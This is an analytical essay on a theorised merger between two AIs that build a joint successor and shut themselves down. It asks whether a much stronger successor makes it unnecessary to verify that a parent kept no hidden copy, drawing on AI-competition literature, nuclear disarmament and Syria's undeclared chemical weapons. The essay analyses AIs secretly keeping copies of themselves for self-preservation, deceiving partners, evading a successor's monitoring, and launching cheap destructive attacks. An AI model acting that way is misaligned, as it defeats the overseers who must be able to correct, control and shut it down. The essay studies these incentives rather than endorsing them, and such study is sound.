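# When a stronger joint successor makes it unnecessary to verify that merging AIs kept no copies

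## How two AIs would merge, and why leftover copies are hard to rule out

Merging is a proposed way for two artificial intelligences (AIs) with different goals to settle their conflict without a fight. The two AIs, A and B (the parents), agree on a mix of their goals and together build a third AI, S (the successor), to pursue it. The parents give S everything they own, delete all their copies, and shut down permanently ("decommissioning"). Nobody has carried out such a merger. The idea comes from a small theoretical literature, mostly on mailing lists and internet forums, about how very capable AIs might deal with each other when no court or police force has authority over them.

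Decommissioning is the weak point because B can watch the construction of S but has no comparable way to see that A kept no copy of itself. A hidden copy, together with any compute, money, keys or equipment it controls, is a remnant. A has the same problem with B, and if either refuses to go ahead until the other proves that it left no remnant, the merger may never happen. Proof may be unnecessary, however, if S is far stronger than anything a parent could have hidden.

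### Why merge at all

In *trade or merge?*, a short message to the SL4 email list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began with two companies that can cooperate by trading or by merging. Trading takes effort, because the companies must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but brings higher agency costs, which arise because managers have their own aims and owners must keep them in line.

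Dai suggested that AIs face the same choice, but that the agency costs of a merger largely disappear for them. If the parents build S to want what they agreed on, they need no managers to keep its goals from changing, and they check it only once, during construction. Two AIs that trade instead of merging must keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements as long as both exist. Dai tentatively concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

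What S wants is a weighted average of what its parents want. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the AI prefers, and the AI acts so as to make the expected number as large as it can. The weight fixes how much each parent's numbers count:

U_S = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B, with w between 0 and 1.

Suppose S can choose among three projects. The first scores 10 for A and 0 for B, the second 0 for A and 10 for B, and the third 7 for each. With w = 0.5 the averages are 5, 5 and 7, so S picks the compromise. With w = 0.8 they are 8, 2 and 7, so S picks A's favourite. The weight is meaningful only if the parents have first fixed a common scale, since otherwise A could multiply all its scores by a thousand and B's would barely affect the choice. S also needs beliefs, so Dai had it average the parents' priors, the probabilities they start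 from, in the same way.

All this assumes that a utility function can describe an AI's aims. Dai, who had himself argued against equating intelligence with optimisation, replied that an AI might first satisfy the goals that are hard to describe this way, such as answering certain philosophical questions, and then optimise for the rest. This works around the difficulty more than it solves it, but the problem of remnants does not depend on the assumption, because any two AIs that replace themselves with a third have to show that they are gone.

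Some pairs of AIs could not merge. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on the same idea, gives the example of an AI designed so that humans can shut down or change both it and its successors. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that lacks this feature. The post also argues that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. A remnant, meaning a copy that stays outside the merger, would then face no legal system, so any restraint on it would have to come from S.

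### The four steps

A merger would run roughly as follows. A and B bargain over the design of S, using any means of communication they like. They build S at a site they both monitor, then gradually transfer their resources to it during a period called the handover. Then A and B shut down, and S pursues their combined goals.

The bargaining is hard, and no accepted theory settles what w should be. A natural starting point is how each side would fare in a war, but using it gives each side a reason to exaggerate its strength. A may also have a real military advantage that would be less useful if B knew about it. B could commit in advance to giving A a larger weight if A's claim passes an agreed test, and they could write that commitment into S, where A can see it. Even so, A reveals something by announcing that it has an advantage. From here on, we assume that the parents have somehow agreed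 on a weight.

The monitored building site addresses a different problem. An AI that wants to prove its intentions can send over its source code, but the recipient can't be sure that the sender really runs that code. Tim Freeman, another contributor to SL4, proposed that A let a new machine replace it, and that A and B jointly monitor the machine's construction so that B sees for itself what code goes in. This becomes a merger if B also shuts down and gives its resources to the new machine.

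Dai relied on the same contrast when he remarked that checking a new AI during construction seems much easier than checking what an existing one is running. He was probably right, but a merger also requires the parents to transfer *all* their assets and disappear, and confirming this means checking the existing AIs, which is the harder task. Freeman's scheme has the same gap, since B learns what the replacement runs but very little about whether the old A still exists somewhere.

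Whichever AI gives up its resources first is vulnerable during the handover. That danger ends once the handover is complete, but a leftover copy could emerge years later.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

The best-known description of such a merger is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the coming years in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, races an invented Chinese one, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, the race continues and the two countries' leading AIs jointly create a "consensus" successor that replaces them both. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they concede that much of it is guesswork. It shows what a merger between rival AIs might look like, but it isn't evidence that one would work.

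*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, doubts that the two AIs would choose this. It argues that an AI's values are fused with its whole architecture, so it may be impossible to extract them and transplant them into a successor in a reasonable time. The rivals might then prefer to fight, or to sign what the critique calls a probabilistic elimination contract, in which chance decides which of them is eliminated.

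The objection about values is serious. If nobody can build an S that faithfully holds the mix, there is no merger and the question of remnants does not come up. But the lottery has the same problem with remnants, because its loser must also shut down and leave nothing behind. The loser has more reason to cheat than a parent in a merger does, because nothing works for its goals after the draw.

Another arrangement leaves the old AIs running. In a comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up to the scenario, a reader imagines a successor called Consensus-1 that enforces a treaty and property rights with a robotic police force. The older AIs build their own chip factories when the humans or Consensus-1 allow it. Nobody there has to prove that a parent is gone. But Consensus-1 knows who the parents are and where to find them, while S would know neither about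 a remnant.

### Why inspection cannot prove that no copy exists

Checking S means checking one machine at a site both parents know. They can examine every component, compare the code they load with the code they agreed on, and keep watching until S runs. This may still be very difficult, because working out what goals a complicated program will pursue is an unsolved problem.

The claim that A kept no copy is about every place a copy could be. Finding one copy refutes it, but finding none proves it only if the search covered all of those places. This is a minor problem for most objects. Someone can confirm in a couple of minutes that there is no elephant in a house, because few places in a house are big enough to hold one.

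An AI with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it takes little effort and leaves the original unchanged. A stored copy that isn't running draws no power and sends no messages, so sensors have nothing to detect. If A encrypted the copy, an inspector who found the drive would see only what looks like random data. A might also have made the copy long before it met B, in which case even the closest monitoring of the merger would start too late to catch the copying.

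Inspecting A instead of the world doesn't help B much either. Even if A opened its entire memory to B, it could already have had a lesser program make the copy and then erased its own record of the order. A would then sincerely believe that it had left nothing behind. B could ask for logs of everything A ever transmitted, but A kept those logs and could have altered them.

Searching is still worth something. Let p be B's initial probability that A hid a copy, and d the chance that B's search would find a copy if there is one. After a search that turns up nothing, the probability that a copy exists is

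p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If B starts with a 50% probability that a copy remains, and the search would catch nine copies in ten (d = 0.9), a clean result lowers that probability to about 9%. A search that catches 99 in 100 lowers it to about 1%. The probability reaches zero only if d is exactly 1. The true value of d is also likely to be lower than the rate measured in a test on randomly placed copies, because an opponent would anticipate where B will search and put the copy elsewhere.

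The parents might want a neutral inspector, but there may not be one. Dai noted this problem in a variant of his proposal for minds that cannot merge outright but can rewrite themselves. Each mind could adopt the combined utility function, and a trusted third party would verify that all of them had done so. But when only two groups are left, there is no third party. Even an inspector whom both sides trusted would have to search the same hiding places, and could give B a better d but not proof that no copies remain.

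### A and B with 100 units each

Suppose, for example, that A and B each hold 100 units of resources, counting computing power, money and equipment together. If they fight, the war destroys 40 units and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 160, so each can expect 80. If they merge honestly, S has 200 units and weighs their goals equally, so each parent's goals get 100 units, 20 more than the parent could expect from fighting.

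Equal weights do not fully determine that division. If each parent's utility counts the units spent on its goals, every way of dividing 200 units gives the same weighted average, 100, and S has no reason to prefer one over another. The parents therefore have to add a rule for ties, which here is that S spends half of whatever it has on each parent's goals.

Now suppose A hides h units along with a copy of itself, while B is honest. S receives 200 − h units and spends half on A's goals. If the hidden copy can use its units undisturbed, and as productively as S would, A's goals receive (200 − h)/2 + h, which is 100 + h/2. B's goals receive only 100 − h/2.

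| Units A hides | Units S receives | Units for A's goals | Units for B's goals | S's units per remnant unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | no remnant |
| 1 | 199 | 100.5 | 99.5 | 199 |
| 10 | 190 | 105 | 95 | 19 |
| 20 | 180 | 110 | 90 | 9 |

On these assumptions, each parent gains by cheating, and B can work that out as easily as A can. If both hide 10 units, S gets 180 and each parent's goals end up with 90 + 10 = 100, the same as if both had been honest. But S now has to use part of its 180 units to guard against two remnants with opposed goals.

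The most important assumption, and a generous one, is that the remnant can use its units undisturbed and as well as S could. The last column of the table counts only units, but S may also get far more out of each unit than a hidden copy of one of its predecessors could. The capability gap, G, accounts for both differences by dividing S's effective strength by the remnant's. If G is large enough, perhaps the 10 units give A no advantage, and B can go ahead with the merger without ever learning whether they exist. But resources that are useless for building anything may still be enough to wreck something, and B would then be wrong to ignore them. Or B might be able to ignore a stored copy with no equipment and look only for remnants with enough equipment to be dangerous, which are bigger and harder to hide.

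B cannot establish that h is zero, so it has to decide whether it needs to. That depends on how large G must be before a remnant stops mattering, whether G stays that large during and after the handover, and whether a remnant too weak to win anything could still benefit by threatening damage.

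## The case that a dominant successor makes hiding pointless

B cannot find out whether A hid a copy, but it can estimate what a copy could achieve once S exists. The dominance argument is that a copy could achieve so little that B can merge without proof that A kept none. The version below is reconstructed from work on other problems, in the literature on competition between AIs, long-lasting institutions and nuclear disarmament.

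1. What a remnant can obtain depends on how strong it is relative to S.
2. After the handover, S holds nearly all the resources and uses each unit at least as well as a remnant could.
3. A's goals already have a share in S, so whatever weakens S also costs A.
4. Hiding a copy costs A something, because A withholds resources from S and risks discovery.
5. Therefore A gains little by hiding a copy, and may lose.

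The merger is designed to give A a share in S. The other premises could be false, and how much A gains or loses depends on numbers that the premises don't specify.

### What A gives up when it hides something

In the earlier example, A gained half a unit for each unit it hid, assuming that the remnant could use its units undisturbed and as productively as S could. To drop both assumptions, let f be the fraction of its resources that S spends on A's goals (one half in the example). Let e be what the remnant accomplishes with a unit, as a fraction of what S would accomplish with it. Let q be the chance that S finds and disables the remnant before it accomplishes anything.

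A unit that A hands over is worth f to A's goals. A unit that A hides is worth (1 − q) × e. Hiding therefore pays only if

(1 − q) × e > f.

Suppose S gets five times as much out of a unit as the remnant does, so e = 0.2. If A hides 10 units, S has 190 and spends 95 on A's goals. The remnant adds the equivalent of 2, for a total of 97, compared with 100 if A had hidden nothing. Detection can also make hiding a losing choice. If the remnant is as productive as S but S catches it 60% of the time, the 10 hidden units return an average of 4, so A's goals get 99 on average.

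The inequality also shows that the argument is strongest when the parents contribute equal resources. Suppose A brings 10 units to a merger, B brings 190, and S spends 5% of its resources on A's goals. Each unit A hands over adds 0.05 units to the resources spent on A's goals. A does better by hiding the unit unless S is at least twenty times as productive as the remnant, catches at least 95% of remnants, or achieves some less extreme combination of the two. A weak parent therefore has more to gain from each unit it hides, although it has fewer units to hide.

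The argument so far applies only to remnants with resources. A copy on a drive withholds almost nothing from S, so A loses almost nothing by keeping it, and A may have a reason to keep it other than fighting S. If S turned out to be faulty, or B cheated during the handover, the copy could start again. If A puts the chance of such a failure at 1% and expects that the copy would then recover 20 units for A's goals, the copy is worth 0.2 units to A, which is tiny but still more than the price of a drive.

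The parents could further discourage hiding by writing a penalty into S. For example, if S ever finds a remnant of A, it might cut the share of resources it devotes to A's goals from 50% to 40%. With 200 units at stake, A would lose 20. Even with a 5% chance of discovery, A's expected loss would be one unit, five times what the stored copy was worth. But B's goals would receive those 20 units, so B could gain by planting a copy of A where S will find it. B may well be able to do so if A revealed its code during the negotiations. The penalty is therefore safe only if S can work out who made a copy as well as whose copy it is.

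### A's incentive and B's risk

The conclusion that A has no reason to hide a copy is easily confused with the conclusion that B has no reason to care if A does, but either can be true when the other is false.

If S is five times as productive as the remnant, hiding 10 units brings A's own goals down from 100 to 97, so A has no reason to do it. If A does it anyway, B loses more than A, because B's goals fall from 100 to 95. A might hide the units by mistake, or might have made a backup years earlier and lost track of it. A might also value its own survival for its own sake, which S can't provide even though it can pursue everything else A wants. In that case, the share in S is worth less to A than the arithmetic implies.

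In the original example, the remnant is as productive as S and nobody disturbs it, so A has a reason to cheat. But if A hides one unit, B still gets 99.5 from the merger, compared with 80 from a war. If the only harm to B is a smaller share, B does better by merging than by fighting as long as A hides fewer than 40 units.

B needs only the second conclusion to go ahead without proof. A's incentives still affect how likely a remnant is to exist, but B doesn't have to be sure of them if a remnant could do little damage. The figure of 40 units depends heavily on that condition. A remnant with a single unit would leave B worse off than a war if it could wreck more than 39 of S's 199 units.

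### Why a small share should stay small

The first premise is that a remnant's prospects depend on its relative strength. Its best-developed support is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The name comes from a proof that the second player has no winning strategy in certain board games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

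Christiano wrote about people competing against an unaligned AI, one whose aims differ from theirs. He assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use.

To apply the assumption to S and a remnant, suppose the remnant has 0.1% of all resources and S has the rest. S could divide its holdings into 999 portions, each as large as the remnant's, and manage every portion the way the remnant manages its own. All thousand portions would then be managed the same way, so if the total is fixed, the remnant can expect about a thousandth of it, which is what it started with. S could presumably do better by using its portions together. To match the remnant's strategy, S only has to be able to think of the same plans,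 which is a modest requirement for an AI that its parents built to be more capable than themselves. It doesn't have to observe what the remnant is doing.

This supports the claim that B would lose little, but it gives less support to the claim that A has no reason to cheat. A remnant that keeps its 0.1% is in the same position that made hiding profitable in the original example. To remove A's incentive, S has to do more than match the remnant, whether by getting more out of each unit, catching the remnant, or penalising A.

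Christiano wrote the post largely to look for ways the assumption could fail, and he considered a failure of alignment the most important. If people can't build AIs that do what they want, an unaligned AI can use strategies they can't copy. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill them, and they would have no equivalent threat to make. People who care less about the distant future will end up with less influence over it, because they spend resources now that others invest. In the comments on the post, he added the case where people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea.

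Some of these exceptions matter less in a merger. S needs no food or air, and nobody is likely to talk it into giving its resources away. The alignment problem becomes the question of whether the parents built S correctly, which they have to settle anyway. Impatience is harder to dismiss, because the remnant's share will grow if the agreed goals require S to spend heavily every year while the remnant reinvests everything. Threats also remain a problem, because the calculation with a thousand portions holds only if nobody can shrink the total.

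### Whether a dominant AI could keep its position

Even if a remnant can expect only its proportional share, B would still like to know that S won't be overthrown by bad luck a century later. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Two AIs that own nearly everything would be setting up a very similar institution if they merged.

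They set three conditions for such a "dominant institution". It must have uncontested military and economic dominance. It must be able to produce any number of AIs that stay loyal to its goals. Those AIs must also try to keep the institution alive and in control for as long as possible.

If these hold, the institution would be hard to remove. It can store copies of everything it needs all over the Earth, so only a worldwide event could stop it from rebuilding. Its own AIs can do all the essential work, so outsiders can't harm it by going on strike and would have to attack. And it can run far more loyal AIs than there are people and disloyal AIs combined, which is enough to watch every one of those people and disloyal AIs.

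Finnveden and colleagues roughly estimate the cost of surveillance. In 2022, renting eight graphics processors cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Running one AI watcher on them day and night would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, and the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. They doubt that an institution would need to watch everybody. A rival building defences strong enough to resist it would probably be easy to notice because it would need so much equipment. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

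They make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be as strong as the institution when the two first met. Their main uncertainty about human-made threats is cybersecurity, because a single hack might cause worldwide problems if power is centralised but not if many separate parties hold it. They also accept that preventing worldwide destruction might take extensive surveillance, though they point out that every civilisation would face the same problem.

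Their case supports S less directly than it seems to, because the institution can count the members of the population it watches and assign a watcher to each, while S has no list of remnants. S would have to watch places where a remnant could grow, such as power stations and chip factories, and it might never detect a copy that stayed small. Survival is also a weaker standard than the one B cares about, since an institution with backups on every continent could survive an attack that destroyed half of what B had hoped to get from the merger.

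Finnveden and colleagues note that a loyal AI may struggle to supervise a more capable one because it may not understand what the other is doing. They suggest that the institution might have to ban AIs better than its own. S is in a better position because a remnant is a copy of one of S's predecessors, so S should understand it well, at least at the start.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a more recent proposal for dominant AIs from the research organisation Forethought, also relies on watching. Forethought worries that settlers in distant star systems might seize other people's resources, cause suffering on an enormous scale, or find a way to destroy the universe. Punishment from another galaxy could arrive millions of years late. Forethought therefore proposes sending with every probe a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, that would hold a decisive strategic advantage over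 everyone else in its star system. To keep that advantage, it might have to monitor industrial build-up and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, and it would probably also audit how the inhabitants use computing power.

The proposal isn't about mergers, but it bears on whether dominance can replace verification. Neither Forethought nor Finnveden and colleagues describe a dominant AI strong enough to stop searching. If S resembles these designs, B doesn't have to finish a search before it signs, because S searches afterwards with the resources of both parents. This is much better for B, which no longer needs proof that there is no copy and can leave the search to a stronger AI whose goals include B's own. But S still has to keep spending resources on the search, whether or not A was honest.

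Forethought also admits that if all nightwatchmen were identical and had the same bug, every colony would be exposed at once, a weakness that applies to S too. Different designs would reduce this danger but raise the chance that at least one is flawed. A remnant is unusually well placed to exploit such a bug, because A helped to design S and may know where its defences are weak. S could redesign its defences after the parents shut down, but its goals could change in any redesign that a parent can't check.

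### An international force to offset hidden bombs

Governments faced a version of B's problem after 1945. Those that agreed to give up nuclear weapons could inspect each other's factories, but could not be sure that a rival had not hidden a few bombs beforehand. *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (The Harvard Crimson, 1955) reports that the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn wanted a United Nations (UN) police force with enough atomic weapons to counterbalance any that the big powers might hide from inspectors. Inspection could control future production, he said, "But you can't inspect the past." A copy that A made before it met B presents the same difficulty. Sohn's answer is close to the dominance argument because he proposed to make hidden weapons useless instead of trying to find them all.

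Sohn and the lawyer Grenville Clark worked out a full plan in their 1958 book *World Peace Through World Law*. WFM Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes it as a carefully drafted series of amendments to the UN Charter, aimed at universal disarmament. Under the plan, a world police force would be the only military force.

The idea of an international force with nuclear weapons is older than the bomb. In *Atoms for Police*, Ryan Musto (2020) traces it to a private note that James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in May 1944. Conant imagined an international commission that would keep a nuclear arsenal in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men to guard it, and could use the bombs against a country that pursued its own. In 1958 the British defence minister, Duncan Sandys, secretly proposed a similar body. He believed it would need "unquestioned military superiority" over every disarmed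 nation, and it would carry nuclear weapons as a hedge against violations.

Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, made the same case at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962. He asked what would happen if all countries destroyed their arsenals but "some wholly irresponsible force" had kept nuclear weapons or made them in secret. He opposed a rule that the UN force could never have such weapons, though he did not insist that it should have them.

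No government built the force. Most of the objections Musto reports were about who would control it, and few people argued that a superior force would be too weak to deal with hidden bombs. Conant himself had second thoughts, and in October 1945 he told Clark he would want the force to have only enough bombs "to destroy a few cities", in case some leader or ideology captured it. George Fielding Eliot, a retired American general, asked who would guard the guardians. The Soviet Union called the American version a ploy to prolong the nuclear threat and dominate other peoples.

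Some also doubted whether the force would act. When Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, proposed in 1945 to give the UN 25 atomic bombs, the *Los Angeles Times* pointed out that the Security Council would face a terrible decision in ordering their use. *The Washington Post* wondered how the force could act against a member with a veto.

The economist Thomas Schelling was no more hopeful about finding a strategy for such a force. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), he considered how an international military authority would deal with industrial powers that had given up their nuclear weapons. He doubted that anyone would find an ideal strategy for it, because strategists already struggled to find one for the existing great powers, whose armed rivalry they knew well. He also left the chain of command open, allowing in a footnote that a distrustful political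 authority might appoint generals to take charge on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

S would avoid several of these problems. It has no member states with vetoes and no officers who might be loyal to their home countries, and the parents examine its goals while they build it. But the worry about guardians remains, because an S strong enough to ignore every remnant is also strong enough to ignore the agreement that created it, and once the parents are gone nobody can correct it. Conant could ask for a smaller arsenal, but A and B can't weaken S without giving up the dominance the argument depends on. They therefore have to be more confident about its goals than they would in a merger where both kept some power.

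The force and S would also deter cheating in different ways. If a government used a hidden bomb, the force could strike its cities and territory in return. S may not know where a remnant is, so the closest S could come to retaliating would be to reduce A's share in the merger. That penalty would deter only a remnant that still cares how much of S's effort goes to A's goals.

### Why disarming to zero is different

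Nuclear disarmament also seems to be a counterexample to the dominance argument, because a very small hidden stock of weapons is often said to matter most when everyone else has disarmed. Schelling held this view in a 2009 article quoted by First Things (2009). He expected that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen or more countries would keep plans to rebuild them at short notice and would prepare to strike each other's nuclear facilities first. In any crisis, he wrote, "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

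In a reply to Schelling, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide the materials for a near-weapons capability. It added that the world could not have disarmed unless relations between the two had already improved. The first point is much less reassuring about AIs, because a copy fits on a drive and any parent could hide one. The second applies only in part, since two AIs might merge because they can't trust each other enough to coexist.

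But a merger differs from disarmament in the respect that matters most to Schelling's warning, which is the value of a hidden weapon. If every other country has destroyed its weapons, a country that hid a single warhead has the only one in the world, so disarmament greatly increases its relative strength. In a merger, the parents hand their weapons to S, which stays fully armed. If A hides one unit, that unit faces 199 others, and A would have been in a far better position against B alone. Sohn's force was meant to have the same effect, since a hidden bomb is worth much less to a government when someone else openly holds more of them.

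The comparison works for coercion and conquest, where each side's prospects depend on what the other side has, but it doesn't work in the same way for damage. A warhead that can no longer force anyone to surrender can still destroy a city, however many warheads the police force owns. S's 199 units might do just as little to limit the damage one hidden unit could do.

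## The case that a small remnant can still do great harm

S's dominance may not be enough to protect B, because winning depends on relative strength, but destroying something may take only a fixed minimum of ability. A remnant far too weak to win anything from S could still have that minimum. B could then lose much of what it expected to gain from the merger, however much stronger S is.

Further growth wouldn't necessarily help S. If S grew tenfold, a device that can destroy one city could still destroy one, though B could be reassured that the city was now a smaller part of the total. That reassurance doesn't hold if the damage spreads by itself, as an engineered disease or a malicious program can, because a larger S gives it more to spread through. The case is therefore most convincing for self-spreading harm, where reaching each further target takes the attacker no extra effort.

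B also has to consider how likely an attack is. The earlier limit of 39 units, above which B would do better in a war, applies only if the damage is certain. Let r be the chance that the remnant attacks and succeeds, and L the number of units it would destroy. B's goals then get (199 − rL)/2 on average, so the limit applies to rL instead of L. If r is below about 20%, B should still prefer the merger to war, even if the remnant could destroy everything (L = 199). If A and B could keep an uneasy truce worth 95 units to each of them instead of fighting, rL would have to stay below 9, and B could accept a remnant that might destroy everything only if r were below about 4.5%.

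### Why attack can be cheaper than defence

A setting is offence-dominant when causing harm takes far fewer resources than preventing it. This happens partly because the attacker often doesn't supply the energy or material that does the damage. Someone who starts a forest fire supplies only a match, and the trees provide the fuel. A virus uses its host's cells to make more of itself. The amount of resources an attacker uses can therefore be a very poor guide to the harm the attack does.

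The number of targets matters too. S has to protect everything B cares about, while the remnant needs to find only one thing that S has left exposed. If S secures 99.9% of 10,000 sites, ten are still open. S could use more resources to secure those ten. How fast the required resources grow with the number of sites helps determine how large the capability gap must be.

A hidden attacker also chooses when to strike. It can wait for years while S spends resources on defense every day, and S can't use its greater strength against an opponent it hasn't located.

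Finally, some harm is permanent. If S loses a factory, it can build another, losing only some resources and time. But if B wanted a particular forest or group of people to survive, nothing S builds later can make up for their destruction. The worldwide backups that Finnveden and colleagues rely on protect only what S can copy. For everything else, S needs its defenses to work the first time, because learning from a failure won't restore what was lost.

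Even with these advantages, attack is harder than defence in some settings. Encrypting a file takes a fraction of a second, while breaking good encryption without the key could take longer than the age of the universe. But a remnant would look for settings where attack is easy, so S gains little from a strong defence in one area if another is undefended.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known account of easy mass destruction is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In a case he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

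Szilard could have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have found it eventually. A government could have banned glass, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities. Even in his optimistic version, the authorities respond with constant surveillance and execute people on the spot for having banned materials.

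Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have very diverse motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

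He also shows that an attack can be harder to carry out and still threaten civilisation if it destroys more. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a disease that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

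The disease is a much better model of a remnant than easy nukes, which are dangerous because many people could build one. If a million people can make a bomb and one in 10,000 would use it, a hundred cities are destroyed. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and a large population is almost certain to contain some. A merger leaves remnants of at most two parents. A million copies of A would all start with A's goals, so they wouldn't have the variety of motives that makes easy nukes so dangerous. B has to worry about which attacks a single remnant could carry out and whether that remnant would want to.

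A remnant might attack because it fears being found. Bostrom describes a case he calls "safe first strike", in which nuclear weapons are easy to find and destroy, so only the side that attacks first survives. Fear alone then gives each side a reason to attack. A remnant that expects S to find it next week is in a similar position, because any weapon it doesn't use now will soon be gone. S's search could therefore bring on the attack it was meant to prevent. This is less likely if the remnant still values A's share in S, since an attack could destroy that share too.

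The hypothesis also gives B a reason to merge. Bostrom's proposed remedies include extremely effective preventive policing and global governance, and S could provide both as long as it kept watching.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction. He also warned against relying too heavily on strong governance because it has its own dangers. The historical record partly supports his doubt. Bostrom himself finds no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, and he notes that no non-state group is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon.

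Hanson's doubt about the trend is less reassuring when the attacker is a remnant. A remnant starts with everything its parent knew, including dangerous knowledge that a small group of people would have to acquire, and its parent was one of the two strongest AIs. B needs to know whether the parents' level of technology allows a catastrophic attack that takes few resources. B can investigate that before it merges, but it may miss an attack that A has discovered and kept secret.

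### Syria's undeclared chemical weapons

Syria's government promised to give up its whole chemical arsenal, which far stronger states wanted gone. According to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2013 to ward off airstrikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that the attack used at least ten rockets and killed more than 1,400 civilians, so a very small part of an arsenal was enough to do great harm.

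Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken them out of the country by mid-2014, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed.

On 4 April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's fact-finding mission confirmed the use of sarin or a very similar substance, and a joint OPCW-UN inquiry held the Syrian government responsible. The government denied ever using chemical weapons. Three days after the attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. A year later, chlorine killed dozens more in Douma, and OPCW investigators eventually attributed that attack to the Syrian air force.

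Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Associated Press reports that Syria had declared 26 locations in 2013 and that the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more. According to a statement by Syria's mission to the OPCW, quoted in Arab 48's *سورية* (2026), 54 of the bombs were similar to those used in the town of Ltamenah in 2017, and 25 were similar to those used near Damascus in 2013. Searchers also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. The new government has an interest in documenting its predecessor's crimes, but the OPCW had itself confirmed that undeclared munitions were found.

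The work was still under way at the end of 2026. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In early November a team identified what was probably more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. By then, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors interview witnesses. Inspectors had suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they made these finds only with the help of a government that wanted them to succeed. S could expect similar help only if A left honest records.

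Hidden weapons can also outlast whoever hid them. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warns that any remaining stockpiles could fall into the wrong hands. Similarly, even if S destroyed the copy of A, the copy's equipment could still be dangerous if someone else found it.

It isn't clear how much of the sarin used in 2017 came from retained stock and how much from new production. The joint inquiry judged that whoever made the Khan Shaykhun sarin had most likely used a precursor, an ingredient that needs one more step to become sarin, from Syria's original stockpile. That sarin would then have involved both retained stock and new production. The bombs found in 2026 don't settle the question, because a bomb of a type used in 2013 could have been made much later.

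The difference matters because retained stock and new production call for different precautions. Retained stock can sit in a bunker with no outward sign, so inspectors have to find it. Production requires ingredients, equipment and activity that inspectors can watch for, but they have to keep watching indefinitely. Chlorine is especially difficult to control because it is an ordinary industrial chemical that no country would be expected to give up. Even a perfect search on the day of the handover would show B only that A had no hidden weapons at that time. A copy of A that survived on a drive could later make them from materials with innocent uses.

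The states that wanted Syria to disarm were more than strong enough to defeat Assad, and their threat of force in 2013 probably made him join the OPCW. But they didn't know where the remaining weapons were, and they weren't willing to fight a major war to find out, especially against a government that Russia was defending. A capability gap protects people only if the stronger side can find the weapon and will act before someone uses it.

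Syria's government was much easier to find than a remnant would be, because its location was known, but it was also far better protected, with an army and a powerful ally. It used its weapons against people inside Syria, never against the United States or the other states threatening it. Superior strength may therefore have deterred attacks on the strong states without protecting anyone else. S would have more reason to act than those states did, because its goals include B's, but it would first have to find the remnant.

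### Whether AI systems copy themselves and protect each other

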